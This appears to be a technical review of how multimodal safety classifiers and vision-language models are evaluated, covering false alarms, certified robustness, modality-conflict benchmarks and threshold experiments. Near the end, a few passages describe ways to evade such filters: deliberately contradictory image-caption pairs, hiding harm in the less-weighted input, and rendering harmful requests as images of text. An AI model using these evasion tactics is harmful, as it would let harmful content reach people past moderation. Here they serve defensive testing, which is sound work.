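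Safety training can cause a model to flag silent audio. MiniCPM-o-4.5 never did so before Wang and colleagues trained it as a classifier. Afterwards it flagged silent audio 96% of the time, while still passing 99% of ordinary spoken questions. An operator who tested only intact recordings would not have noticed the change. Lost soundtracks are common enough that any acceptance test should include a silent clip.

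The fifth column comes from pairs in which both parts are harmless. Wang and colleagues randomly paired harmless pictures, recordings and videos with instructions whose wording often appears in harmful requests, such as a demand for detailed steps to perform the activity shown. On average, the 15 models flagged 46% of the picture pairs, 29% of the audio pairs and 39% of the video pairs. Many of these pairs make little sense, since the instruction may refer to a phrase that the picture does not contain. A careful human moderator might therefore hesitate over some of them, but probably not over half.

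The last column covers cases where the text and the picture are each harmless but are dangerous together, like the caption "I want to fly" with the rooftop photograph. The models caught 39% of these cases on average, with no input damaged or missing. OmniGuard-7B, built by the team whose work the rooftop example comes from, caught 8%.

Models with high scores in the last column often raised many false alarms too. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B caught 73% of the combined harms but also flagged 74% of the harmless picture pairs, while OmniGuard-7B flagged few of either. The two tests use different pictures and texts, so they do not allow a proper calculation of d', but the results make it doubtful that GuardReasoner-Omni-7B is better at telling harmful combinations from harmless ones. The evidence is stronger for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which caught 71% of the combined harms and flagged 37% of the harmless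 pairs.

These hit rates also limit what a test with damaged inputs could show. A classifier that misses 92% of the combined harms when both inputs are intact can lose only the 8% it catches when the picture is blurred. It would therefore look stable in a robustness test that recorded only changed answers.

Wang and colleagues tested audio and video only with intact and empty recordings, so their results give the ends of a psychometric function but not the threshold between them. The privacy and question-answering studies above used graded damage, but only on images. None of these studies shows how much hiss or how many lost frames a safety classifier can tolerate, and none reports a company's test of its own deployed filter.

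### Certified robustness

A benchmark tests only a sample of damaged inputs, so it can't rule out failures on others. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no input within a stated distance of the original will change the answer. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives such a guarantee for images and text together and applies it to LLaVA-Guard, a dedicated safety classifier.

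The method, randomized smoothing, builds a second, "smoothed" classifier around the original. It makes 10,000 noisy copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each and records the share p labeled "unsafe". The smoothed classifier labels the input "unsafe" if p is above a decision threshold τ. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to LLaVA-Guard on its own.

For pictures alone, the mathematics follows from signal detection theory. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and someone alters the picture by a total distance r. (The distance is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes.) The noisy copies of the original and of the altered picture then form two overlapping normal distributions with means r apart. No classifier that receives only noisy copies can tell the two apart with a d' greater than r/σ. If p′ is the share of "unsafe"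 answers after the change, it follows that

z(p) − z(p′) ≤ r/σ

The answer stays "unsafe" as long as p′ is above τ, which is certain for any change smaller than

r = σ × [z(p) − z(τ)]

This is the certified radius. Because p is estimated from a finite number of copies, the calculation uses a lower bound on p that holds with 99% confidence.

Text needs a different kind of noise. In the main experiment, someone may add up to d tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of the prompt, and the smoothing replaces each added token with a random one with probability 0.25. Separate guarantees for the picture and the text do not cover changes to both at once, because each assumes that the other input is unchanged.

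Delattre and colleagues therefore calculate the worst case for the text and picture jointly. For every possible noisy copy, they divide the probability of getting it from the altered input by the probability of getting it from the original. This ratio is the product of separate ratios for the text and the picture. The least stable classifier compatible with the observed p labels only the copies with the lowest ratios "unsafe", since the alteration reduces their probability by the largest factor. The share of the altered input's noisy copies that this hypothetical classifier would still label "unsafe" is the guaranteed minimum for the real one.

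The certificate covers only "unsafe" verdicts and does not guarantee that a safe input will still be classified as safe. This is a serious omission because Delattre and colleagues set the threshold τ at 0.000046, so the smoothed classifier returns "unsafe" if as few as one in 20,000 noisy copies is classified that way. They call this setting conservative. The filter will rarely let harm through, but the low threshold also makes certificates much easier to obtain. With σ = 1, a certified radius of 3.99 requires 99.997% of the copies to be classified as "unsafe" under the usual majority rule (τ = 0.5), but only about 53% with their τ. Four "unsafe" results among 10,000 copies are enough to put the lower bound above τ and certify a very small radius. A harmless post must be classified as "safe" in practically every copy to pass the filter, so the smoothed classifier's false-alarm rate is as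 important as its certified radius.

For the test, Delattre and colleagues built 400 pairs from a collection of hateful memes. LLaVA-Guard called each text safe alone and each picture safe alone, but called the pair unsafe. They then kept only pairs for which at least one of the methods under comparison certified something, which left 100. The averages over those 100 were:

| Method | Certified picture radius | Certified number of added tokens |
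|---|---|---|
| Picture smoothing only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text smoothing only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint smoothing | 3.76 (with one token added) | 3.07 |

The joint guarantee is only slightly weaker than the separate ones. This is the paper's main practical result, and the comparison is fair because all three methods were tested on the same pairs. However, the selection raised the absolute values by removing the 300 pairs without a certificate. If those count as zero, the joint averages fall to 0.94 for the picture and 0.77 for the text. The method also has narrow coverage on a general safety benchmark, where just 7.5% of 1,680 samples were of the required type, harmful only when picture and text are combined.

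The guarantee for text is also much smaller if someone can change tokens anywhere in the prompt. Joint smoothing then certified an average of 0.33 tokens, so for most pairs it could not guarantee that the verdict would stay the same if one token changed. Delattre and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, where one or two words often decide whether the meaning is harmful.

For a 224 by 224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a certified radius of 3.76 corresponds to changing every value by about 2.5 levels out of 255, or a PSNR of 40 dB. The mildest JPEG compression in Becker and colleagues' table has a PSNR of 28 dB, which at the same image size is a distance of about 15, four times the certified radius. The certificate covers every possible change within its radius, including changes designed to deceive the classifier, but ordinary compression and blur lie far outside it, so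 testers still have to apply them to images and count the errors.

Joint certification is also slow, at about 500 seconds per input on a high-end graphics processor, nearly all of it spent running LLaVA-Guard on the noisy copies. The noise also lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, mainly through random word replacement.

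## Experiments in which image, text and sound disagree

Even a sharp photograph and a clear caption can mislead a classifier if they contradict each other. Conflict experiments measure which one the classifier's answer follows. The experiments below all tested general multimodal models, not dedicated screening classifiers, so they suggest weaknesses to look for in a safety filter but do not show that any particular filter has them.

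### Building a conflict trial

*Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces MC², a benchmark of 2,000 trials in which an image and a text support different answers to a question. The model chooses between the two answers. In one trial, the picture shows a birthday cake shaped like a fire truck, the text describes a cake that looks like a police car, and the question asks what shape the cake is. The text otherwise fits the scene, so the two inputs disagree only on the point in question.

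When a picture and a text conflict, a model's choice between them shows a preference only if the model can get an answer from each one alone. A model that can't recognise a fire truck in icing can do little but follow the text. Zhang, Ma and colleagues therefore used two weak models to filter out trials that were hard to answer from one input alone, and three people checked that the picture and the text supported different answers. The models in the main test scored above 95% when given either input alone.

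Each question appears twice, with the options in opposite orders, and an answer counts only if the model picks it both times. This guards against position lock, where a model gives the same letter regardless of which option it labels. An undecided model may not split its answers evenly. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, told seven models to choose at random among equivalent options, 50 times per question. On picture questions in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices had only 7% of the entropy of an even spread, so it picked the same option nearly every time. Without the swap, this kind of habit could look like a strong preference for the picture or the text.

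### Answers that follow neither input

Some answers fit neither input, and others change when the options change places. Let V be the percentage of all trials that follow the picture, T the percentage that follow the text, and O the percentage left over. Zhang, Ma and colleagues leave out O and define modality preference as

Vision Ratio = V / (V + T)

The next table shows four of their models. The last column gives the range the ratio could take if the omitted trials were included. The lower figure is the ratio if all of them are counted for the text, and the higher figure is the ratio if all are counted for the picture.

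| Model | V, % | T, % | O, % | Vision Ratio, % | Possible range, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA1.5-7B | 11.9 | 77.2 | 10.9 | 13.4 | 11.9–22.8 |
| InternVL3-14B | 45.8 | 37.5 | 16.7 | 55.0 | 45.8–62.5 |
| InternVL3-38B | 51.1 | 30.8 | 18.1 | 62.4 | 51.1–69.2 |
| Qwen2.5VL-72B | 73.4 | 20.0 | 6.6 | 78.6 | 73.4–80.0 |

InternVL3-14B has a Vision Ratio above 50%, but its answer matched the picture in fewer than half of the trials. Its range includes 50%, so the benchmark results don't show which input the model favours. The omitted trials don't change the conclusion for LLaVA1.5-7B or Qwen2.5VL-72B.

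The omission matters more when testers degrade the inputs. Suppose a model follows the picture in 60% of clean trials and the text in 30%, and blur lowers these to 20% and 10%. The Vision Ratio is 67% in both cases, although the share of unusable answers has risen from 10% to 70%. Reporting V, T and O separately makes this change visible.

The average also depends on the mix of questions. InternVL3-14B had a Vision Ratio of 90% when asked what object the picture showed, but 30% when asked what someone was feeling. GPT-4o-mini followed the picture on 94% of sports questions and 19% of counting questions. A benchmark with more counting questions would have measured a stronger preference for text in GPT-4o-mini.

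### Blurring the picture during a conflict

In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) blurred the MC² pictures at three levels and tested Qwen3-VL-8B with and without the conflicting text.

| | No blur | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture alone: correct, % | 85.40 | 84.10 | 77.35 | 65.10 |
| Conflict: answer follows the picture, % | 47.25 | 40.00 | 14.10 | 3.20 |
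| Conflict: answer follows the text, % | 42.20 | 49.25 | 73.95 | 84.65 |
| Conflict: neither, % | 10.55 | 10.75 | 11.95 | 12.15 |

With clear pictures, the model followed the picture 5.05 points more often than the text. At level 1, it followed the text 9.25 points more often. A straight line between the two puts the point of equal influence at

5.05 / (5.05 + 9.25) = 0.35

or about a third of the way from no blur to level 1. The standard error of each difference is about 2 points for 2,000 trials, so the crossing probably does lie in that interval. Its exact place is less certain, because it rests on two points and the curve between them may not be straight.

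The crossing point is the amount of blur at which the picture has no more influence on the answer than a contradictory text. Accuracy from the picture alone is about 84.9% at that point, only half a point below its value for clear pictures, so a test of that accuracy alone would show almost no effect of blur. At level 2, the model still answered 77% of questions correctly from the blurred picture alone, but it gave the picture's answer in only 14% of conflicts. So on at least 63% of the questions, the model answered correctly from the picture alone but gave a different answer when the text was present.

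The switch to text could still be rational. The model scored 87.85% from the conflicting text alone, slightly more than from the clear pictures. An observer that always followed the more reliable input would therefore choose the text at every level of blur. If the two inputs were equally reliable when the pictures were clear, it would switch completely to the text at the slightest blur. There is no basis for calling either answer wrong without knowing which input is true.

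The crossing also depends on the text. A vaguer description would presumably have less influence, so the picture could be blurred more before the model followed both equally often. Three other models in the same study already followed the text more often than the picture when the pictures were clear (55–57% of trials against 30–33%). A tester would have to degrade the text to find a crossing for these models.

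### Preference and relative uncertainty

Models may switch sharply because they follow whichever input leaves them less uncertain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, tested this idea with simple pictures of coloured shapes. They made the pictures harder to interpret by shrinking the target shape, partly hiding it or adding other shapes. They made the text harder by replacing a plain statement of the colour with a clue, for example that the square is the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings.

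For every trial, they first gave the model each input alone and measured the entropy of its answer. Entropy is close to zero when the model puts nearly all its probability on one word and higher when it spreads the probability over several. With H_t for the text alone and H_v for the picture alone, relative uncertainty is

ΔH = 2 × (H_t − H_v) / (H_t + H_v)

If H_t is 0.2 and H_v is 0.6, ΔH is −1, which means the model is more certain of the text. For all six models, the share of answers that followed the text fell steadily as ΔH rose. Pan and colleagues' result fits this pattern, since blur should make the model less certain of the picture without affecting its certainty about the text, though they reported accuracy rather than entropy. The pattern would also help explain why Zhang, Ma and colleagues found a correlation of 0.964 between Vision Ratio and general visual ability across ten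 models, because a model that reads pictures well will be less uncertain about them.

Uncertainty did not fully explain which input a model followed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues define a model's balance point as the ΔH at which it follows each input half of the time, and they treat this as its inherent preference. The Qwen models had negative balance points, so the text had to be clearer than the picture to have equal influence. The LLaVA models' balance points were near zero or positive. A plain ratio of how often a model follows each input can hide this preference. Qwen2-VL followed the picture more often than Qwen2.5-VL did, mainly because more of these particular pictures were easy for it, but Qwen2.5-VL had the more negative balance point and so the stronger inherent preference for pictures.

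The balance point reflects both a model's preference and how strongly uncertainty affects its choice, so it is not a pure measure of preference, just as the 50% "yes" point was not a pure measure of vision. Suppose the log-odds of following the text are b − g × ΔH, where b is the preference when both inputs are equally uncertain and g is the strength of the uncertainty effect. The balance point is then b/g. Two models with b = −1 both follow the text 27% of the time when ΔH is zero, but their balance points are −1 if g is 1 and −0.5 if g is 2. The share of text-following answers at ΔH = 0 would measure preference more directly.

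The formula for ΔH also has a weakness, because it ignores how large the entropies are overall. Entropies of 0.001 and 0.003 give the same ΔH as entropies of 0.2 and 0.6, although in the first case the model is almost certain of both answers. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues split the trials by total entropy, the steady decline appeared in both the low and high groups, but the balance points shifted slightly. So even the "inherent" part of the preference varies somewhat with the difficulty of the trials.

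### Text, picture and sound together

Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, added sound. Each of their 1,000 trials combined a sentence, a picture and a recording from three different categories, such as animals, vehicles and musical instruments. The question was what the example was mainly about, and each of the three options matched one input. The measure was the selection rate:

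selection rate of an input = trials in which the answer matches that input / all trials

A model with no preference would have a rate of one third for each input.

Eight of the ten models chose the answer that matched the image in more than half of the trials, with Gemini 3 Flash the highest at 82%. The other two, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, each chose the answer that matched the text in 52% of trials. No model chose the answer that matched the sound in more than about a fifth of trials, and most did so in a tenth or fewer.

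Yan and colleagues also tested the inputs in pairs. When given only a picture and text, every model favoured the picture, including the two that had favoured the text when all three inputs were present. For those two models, adding a recording switched the preference from picture to text, even though they rarely followed the recording itself. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model gives each kind of input a fixed weight and follows the one with the highest weight.

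The rates for sound may be low partly because a squawk in a recording is harder to identify than a sentence stating that a bird is squawking. The selection rate doesn't show whether a model ignored a recording or failed to recognise it. Measuring accuracy on each recording alone would help to separate these two cases, and the next experiment did this for speech.

### The order of the evidence

If a picture always comes before the text, a preference for text could be a preference for whatever comes last. In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) swapped only the positions of an attachment, which was a photograph or a speech recording, and a written description that contradicted it. Each prompt began with an instruction to answer from the attachment and ended with the question, with the attachment and description in between. The attachment's answer was the right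 one because the instruction named it as the source.

The team tested six fairly small open models, three with photographs and three with speech, on two datasets each. The table shows four of the twelve model-dataset pairs.

| Model and dataset | Attachment alone, % correct | Description last, % correct | Attachment last, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3, photographs (VQAv2) | 97.5 | 66.9 | 95.0 |
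| Pixtral, photographs (GQA) | 91.5 | 23.5 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio, speech (Fluent Speech Commands) | 98.1 | 20.2 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, speech (SLURP) | 91.0 | 19.4 | 29.2 |

Moving the attachment to the end raised accuracy by 9.8 to 28.1 points in all twelve combinations. The speech models performed well on the recordings alone, so their errors under conflict came from the influence of the text rather than from difficulty processing the audio.

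When the description was unrelated to the attachment instead of contradicting it, the same swap changed accuracy by between −2.1 and +5.8 points. So the effect depends largely on the contradiction and is not a general benefit of placing the attachment close to the question. Telling the vision models to prioritize the image when it disagreed with the description left the effect of order at 89–145% of its original size.

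The measured effect of input order can reverse when other parts of the prompt move along with the evidence. An earlier benchmark, *Words or Vision*, found that placing the image last made a model follow the text more. In its prompts, the task instructions and a warning about unreliable text moved together with the text. Li, Wang and colleagues repeated this design with Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 807 questions that the model could answer from either input alone. Moving the image last lowered the share of answers that followed the image by 28.6 points. When they kept the instructions and the warning fixed at the start, the same move raised that share by 9.5 points.

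In six of the twelve combinations, the model gave the attachment's answer less than half the time in both orders, so order explains only part of the preference for text there. In three, it gave the attachment's answer more than half the time in both orders. In the other three, moving the attachment to the end raised the rate at which the model gave the attachment's answer from below half to above half.

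### Does a model have a fixed preference?

Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, found that swapping the order could reverse even a strong preference. They gave 13 models two passages that supported different answers, one as ordinary text and one as an image of the printed words, and both contradicted what the model had answered from memory. Their measure G compares how often the model followed each passage in all three of its attempts:

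G = 100 × (image-following rate − text-following rate) / (image-following rate + text-following rate)

G is the Vision Ratio on a different scale, where 0 means no preference, +100 means the model always follows the image and −100 means it always follows the text. On the ConflictQA dataset, InternVL3-38B had a G of −21 with the image first and +85 with the image last, equivalent to Vision Ratios of 39% and 92%. Changing the order reversed the sign of G for 8 of the 13 models on ConflictQA and 6 of the 13 on a second dataset, NQ-SWAP, though one of those six changes was trivial, from +0.9 to −0.8.

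Lee and colleagues' results are more regular than their description of the preferred input as "essentially arbitrary" suggests. With the image last, G moved towards the image in 11 of 13 models on ConflictQA, the same effect that Li, Wang and colleagues found with photographs and speech. On NQ-SWAP it did so in only 8 of 13. NQ-SWAP creates a contradiction by changing only the answer within a passage, while ConflictQA uses separately written passages. Lee and colleagues suggest that preferences grow as the two passages differ more, which is plausible but untested.

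When the models received a single passage that contradicted their memory, most followed it about equally often whether it was text or an image. With a single passage, G was 0.5 for InternVL3-38B on ConflictQA. The model showed strong preferences only when it received two competing passages.

Pan and colleagues' results show that the benchmark matters a great deal for pictures of ordinary scenes, as well as for printed words. Each cell below gives the percentage of answers that followed the picture, then the percentage that followed the text, when models were not told which to trust.

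| Model | MMCD | MC² | CLASH | CorrelationQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93 / 7 | 47 / 42 | 67 / 28 | 20 / 51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 / 93 | 33 / 55 | 51 / 45 | 22 / 47 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 98 / 2 | 33 / 55 | 46 / 50 | 18 / 45 |
| InternVL3-8B | 37 / 63 | 30 / 57 | 62 / 33 | 18 / 49 |

Every model favoured the picture on at least one benchmark and the text on at least one other. On MMCD, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the share of answers that followed the picture from 93% to 38% for Qwen3-VL and raised it from 7% to 79% for Qwen2.5-VL.

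Studies can disagree about which input a model favors even when they test the same model on the same benchmark. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the picture in 52% of MC² trials and the text in 35%, while Pan and colleagues found that it followed the picture in 33% and the text in 55%. The model's accuracy from the picture alone was also above 95% in one study and 84% in the other, so the two teams probably prompted the model or scored its answers differently.

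These models therefore seem unlikely to have a general, fixed preference for one kind of input. Some preferences are stable within a given experimental design. In Lee and colleagues' two-passage test, for example, both LLaVA models favoured text and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured images, in both orders and on both datasets. But a claim that a model favours text should specify the prompt, the order of the inputs, the kind of question and the clarity of each input. To compare models, or to follow one model across levels of blur, a tester has to keep the other conditions constant and average over both orders.

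### Averaging noisy cues and separating sources

A conflict trial with two options forces the model to choose one input's answer. When the answer is a quantity, an observer can also combine the inputs. Suppose a picture suggests that someone is standing 10 metres above the ground, with an error whose standard deviation is σ₁ = 1 metre, and a caption suggests 12 metres, with σ₂ = 2 metres. If the errors are independent and an observer gives the picture a weight w, the variance of the weighted average is

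w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

This is smallest when each weight is proportional to the inverse of that cue's variance:

w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8

The best estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4 metres. Its variance is 0.8, so its standard deviation is 0.89 metres, lower than for either cue alone. Equal weights would give a standard deviation of 1.12 metres, which is less precise than using the picture alone. If blur raised σ₁ to 2 metres, the picture's weight should fall to 0.5. *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (Ernst and Banks, 2002) reports that people combine sight and touch in nearly this way.

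The rule assumes that both cues describe the same thing. The caption "Standing on the gym floor" suggests a height of zero, and the rule then gives 8 metres, which neither input supports. When both cues describe the same scene, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(1 + 4) = 2.24 metres. A difference of 2 metres is then ordinary, but one of 10 metres would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 cases. The caption is much more likely to be false, a joke, or from another photograph.

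*Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Körding and colleagues, 2007) models an observer who also judges whether two signals have the same source. In a simplified version, suppose that a shared source and separate sources are equally likely beforehand, and that estimates from unrelated scenes differ with a standard deviation of 10 metres. Bayes' rule then gives a 75% probability of a shared source when the estimates differ by 2 metres, and 0.03% when they differ by 10. The observer should therefore mostly average the estimates when they differ by 2 metres, but keep them apart at 10 metres and use the one that answers the question.

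A screening classifier that merges its inputs into a single score can fail to distinguish conflicting inputs from unclear ones. If the picture alone would score 0.95 for "unsafe" and the caption alone 0.05, their average is 0.5, the same as the score for a post whose picture and caption are both unclear. A human reviewer might want to see the contradiction in the first post, while the second may only need a better copy of the picture.

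### BayesBench

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tests whether general models give more weight to more reliable inputs. In three of the tasks in its benchmark, BayesBench, a model estimates where a marker lies on a line, the ratio of two lines' lengths, or the straight-line distance between the ends of a path through a maze. The model receives the stimulus as a picture, text or both. The text draws the lines with keyboard characters in the line tasks and describes the path in words in the maze task.

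For each of nine models, Ma and colleagues measured the variance of the model's answers to the picture alone and to the text alone, and used these variances to calculate the best weighted average of the two sets of answers. They then compared the error of this average with the error of the model's answers when it had both inputs.

GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models but combined its inputs poorly. On the maze task, its error was 1% of the error from always guessing the middle of the range when it had the text, and 20% when it had the picture. Treating these errors as standard deviations gives an ideal weight for the picture of

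0.01² / (0.01² + 0.20²) = 0.0025

or a quarter of one per cent. The picture should have had almost no effect, but it still pulled the model's answers away from the nearly perfect estimate it could get from the text. This matters for degraded inputs, because a model can only cope with a badly damaged picture next to a clear text if it can reduce the picture's influence almost to nothing. On the line-ratio task, many models did give the picture less weight when it was blurred.

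Llama-4 Maverick did better than the best weighted average. Ma and colleagues suggest that the model is more efficient than some biological systems, including people. They base the claim about people on earlier studies, not a direct comparison, and used their own human participants as a general reference for the tasks. A simpler explanation is that a model given both inputs can use one to correct a misreading of the other, while the weighted average only combines two finished answers.

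Both inputs in BayesBench describe the same stimulus, so the benchmark measures how well a model averages them when averaging is appropriate. It does not test whether the model detects when two inputs contradict each other.

### Why a screening classifier needs a stated policy

Even after measuring which modality a screening classifier prefers, a tester needs a rule for which posts it should flag in order to score its answer to a conflict as a hit or a false alarm. An operator might want to flag a post if either input is harmful alone, if the two are harmful together, or if one specified input is harmful, whatever the other contains. These three rules give different labels to the same invented posts.

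| Post | Harm in either input | Harm in the combination | Trust the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooftop photo, "I want to fly" | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Photo of a bleeding man, "My make-up for tonight's play" | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Photo of a birthday cake, with a written threat to kill someone | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |

A classifier that labels the three posts "safe", "unsafe" and "unsafe" is correct on all three under the first rule, one under the second and two under the third.

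Modality preference is a poor summary of performance when harm in either input is enough to make the whole item harmful. If the picture alone is harmful in half of the conflict trials and the text alone in the other half, a perfect classifier follows whichever input is harmful, so its preference is 50%, the same as for a classifier that picks an input at random. The tester has to report separate hit rates for harmful pictures and harmful texts.

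When the label depends on the combination of inputs, answers should not be classified as picture-following or text-following. The make-up caption changes what the photograph means, so a classifier has to use both to reach "safe". Models often fail at this even with undamaged inputs, as their low recall on jointly harmful pairs showed.

When inputs conflict, the right answer is clearest if the model is told to follow one named input, but the model may not do so. In tests by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, an instruction to answer from the picture raised the share of answers that followed the picture from 46% to 88% for InternVL3-14B, but left it practically unchanged for Qwen2.5VL-7B (52% before, 51% after).

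Pan and colleagues compared several remedies for Qwen3-VL on MC². When the picture and text conflicted, adding an instruction raised the share of answers that followed the picture from 47% to 61%. Making 30 of the model's more than 1,000 attention heads (components that control which parts of the input it draws on) favour the picture raised the share to 79.5%. Leaving out the text did better still, with 85.4% of answers correct.

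Leaving the text out has a cost when the text is accurate. With a picture and a text that agreed, the model scored 94.5%. If q is the share of posts whose text contradicts the picture, and the text agrees with the picture in all the others, then including the text without any other remedy is better as long as

94.5 × (1 − q) + 47.25 × q > 85.4

which holds for q below 19%. That calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and assumes that contradictions arise by accident. Someone who wants to get a harmful post past the filter can choose to include one.

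Zhang, Ma and colleagues warn that people could hide harmful content in the input that a model relies on more. For a screening classifier, the input it relies on less seems the better hiding place, since a classifier that relies mostly on the caption will tend to pass a harmful picture with a harmless caption. Even when the inputs don't conflict, the form of a request can matter. Lee and colleagues found that attacks on general models succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points on average, when harmful requests were shown as images of text instead of ordinary text. An operator who wants to flag harm in either input therefore needs to test the same harmful content in each, paired with harmless content in the other, and to present the two inputs in both orders.

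## Threshold experiments on multimodal models

The benchmarks above used pictures damaged at a few fixed levels. A threshold experiment changes one property of the stimulus in small steps to find where an observer's answers change.

### From summary scores to curves

RichardWebster and colleagues built PsyPhy in 2016 because a benchmark average does not show which conditions make a network fail. They tested AlexNet, CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. All five networks had learned to name the object in a photograph, and none accepted text or sound, so PsyPhy is a precedent for the method but not evidence about multimodal models.

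For each kind of object, the software first found the picture that the network recognised with the highest confidence, then damaged it in 200 steps. Because the response starts at its highest, damage can only weaken it, which gives a clean curve. But the curve describes only these high-confidence pictures, and ordinary ones will probably fail after less damage.

When the networks had to choose among 1,000 object names, their accuracy fell quickly as the contrast increased. Lowering the contrast did little harm until the object was very faint.

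RichardWebster and colleagues also noticed that the five networks had similar curves, and concluded that training data influences behaviour more than architecture does. The experiment only weakly supports this conclusion. These architectures made little difference, but all five networks had the same training data, so the experiment didn't test the effect of changing it.

### Measuring contrast sensitivity with questions

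*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* applied the approach to general multimodal models that answer in words. Contrast is how far the light and dark parts of a picture depart from its average brightness. People need less contrast to see moderately fine patterns than very coarse or very fine ones. Vision scientists describe this with the contrast sensitivity function, which gives sensitivity (1 divided by the threshold contrast) at each spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field.

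The stimuli were random noise, filtered to keep only a narrow band of frequencies. A low band looks like soft blotches and a high band like fine grain. Each band came in 160 contrasts, evenly spaced from 0 to 0.8. The researchers asked whether a pattern was present, using 25 wordings, and showed 10 images for each combination of contrast and wording. One model therefore needs

160 × 10 × 25 = 40,000 queries

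for each spatial frequency, or 320,000 for the eight models in the main comparison. The adaptive procedures described earlier would need far fewer.

For each wording and frequency, the researchers fitted a Weibull curve to the share of "yes" answers:

P(c) = 1 − exp[−(c/α)^β]

where c is the contrast, α sets the curve's position and β its steepness. The 50% threshold is therefore α × (ln 2)^(1/β). A model with a threshold of 0.02 has a sensitivity of 50. The researchers averaged the results over all wordings and compared the curve with a standard human one, using the correlation for its shape and the root mean square error for its height.

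| Model | Correlation with the human curve | Error, in units of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 0.86 | 131.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.84 | 131.6 |
| Magma-8B | 0.76 | 131.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.54 | 109.8 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 0.31 | 130.6 |

Qwen2.5VL-3B's sensitivity curve had the most human-like shape, while LLaVA-1.5-7B's had the smallest error. The two measures rank the models differently because correlation ignores the height of the curve. A model with almost no sensitivity at any frequency would have an error about equal to the average height of the human curve. Four models have errors between 130.6 and 131.6, which suggests that they are near this value. If so, Qwen2.5VL-3B's curve rises and falls in roughly the right places but is very low throughout.

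The InternVL2.5 models often changed their answer when the question was reworded, while LLaVA-1.5's answers were steadier. Some of the 25 questions also differ in meaning. For filtered noise, the literal answer to "Is there a noise on the image?" is "yes", but a careful observer could answer "no" to "Is there a motif on the image?" The variation therefore reflects both instability and reasonable responses to different questions.

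The study also reports that the curves predict which kinds of image damage will reduce a model's accuracy most. The researchers removed one frequency band at a time from Imagenette, a set of photographs of ten easily distinguished kinds of object. In a second test, they added noise in one band instead. They kept the average pixel error the same for every band. InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B both lost the most accuracy at the frequencies where their measured sensitivity peaked.

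The result is promising, but it covers only two models from one family, both with a clear peak in sensitivity. The study calls the added noise "adversarial", although it was random and not designed to exploit a weakness in either model. A simpler explanation for the result is that some bands carry more of the outlines that any system needs to recognise objects. A stronger test would use models whose sensitivity peaks at different frequencies and check whether the losses move with the peaks.

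### Separating vision from willingness to say "yes"

At zero contrast, the fitted formula gives P(0) = 0 for any α and β, so it cannot represent false alarms, in which a model reports a pattern in a blank image. If a model does produce false alarms, a more lenient cut-off lowers the threshold even though the model's vision has not changed, as derived earlier. The invented answers below illustrate this for one model and two wordings.

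| Contrast | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to wording 1, % | 2.3 | 16 | 50 | 84 |
| "Yes" to wording 2, % | 16 | 50 | 84 | 97.7 |

The 50% threshold is 0.04 with the first wording and 0.02 with the second, although d' is the same for both wordings at every contrast.

A model that answered "yes" to nearly everything would give steady answers across wordings and have high measured sensitivity. LLaVA-1.5 had relatively steady answers and the smallest error against the human curve. It may detect low contrasts better than the other models, but the published thresholds are also consistent with a bias towards "yes".

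The data probably already contain much of the evidence needed to decide whether wording affects the criterion or sensitivity. A change of wording that moves only the criterion shifts z of the "yes" rate by the same amount at every contrast, as in the table, where z is always 1 higher in the second row. So if z is plotted against contrast for each of the 25 wordings, the curves should be parallel if wording affects only the criterion, and differ in steepness if it affects sensitivity. Dong and colleagues use the same principle with text models, treating the slope of the "yes" curve as the counterpart of d'.

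*A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) describes the guess rate as the rate of "yes" answers when there is no stimulus. Adding it to the Weibull formula would let the curve start above zero, but the midpoint between the start and the top would still depend on the cut-off. In the example, the midpoints are at contrasts of 0.041 and 0.024, so most of the false difference would remain.

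Estimating the false-alarm rate also requires better data. The study included zero contrast, but at that level all 10 noise images for each wording are the same uniform grey. A model that answers deterministically would therefore have a false-alarm rate of either 0% or 100% for each wording. Pooling the wordings would give an intermediate rate but understate d'. For example, if one wording has a hit rate of 97.7% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, and another has 50% and 2.3%, d' is 2 for each. The pooled rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d' of only 1.3. If the blank images varied slightly in brightness, the tester could estimate a separate false-alarm rate for each wording.

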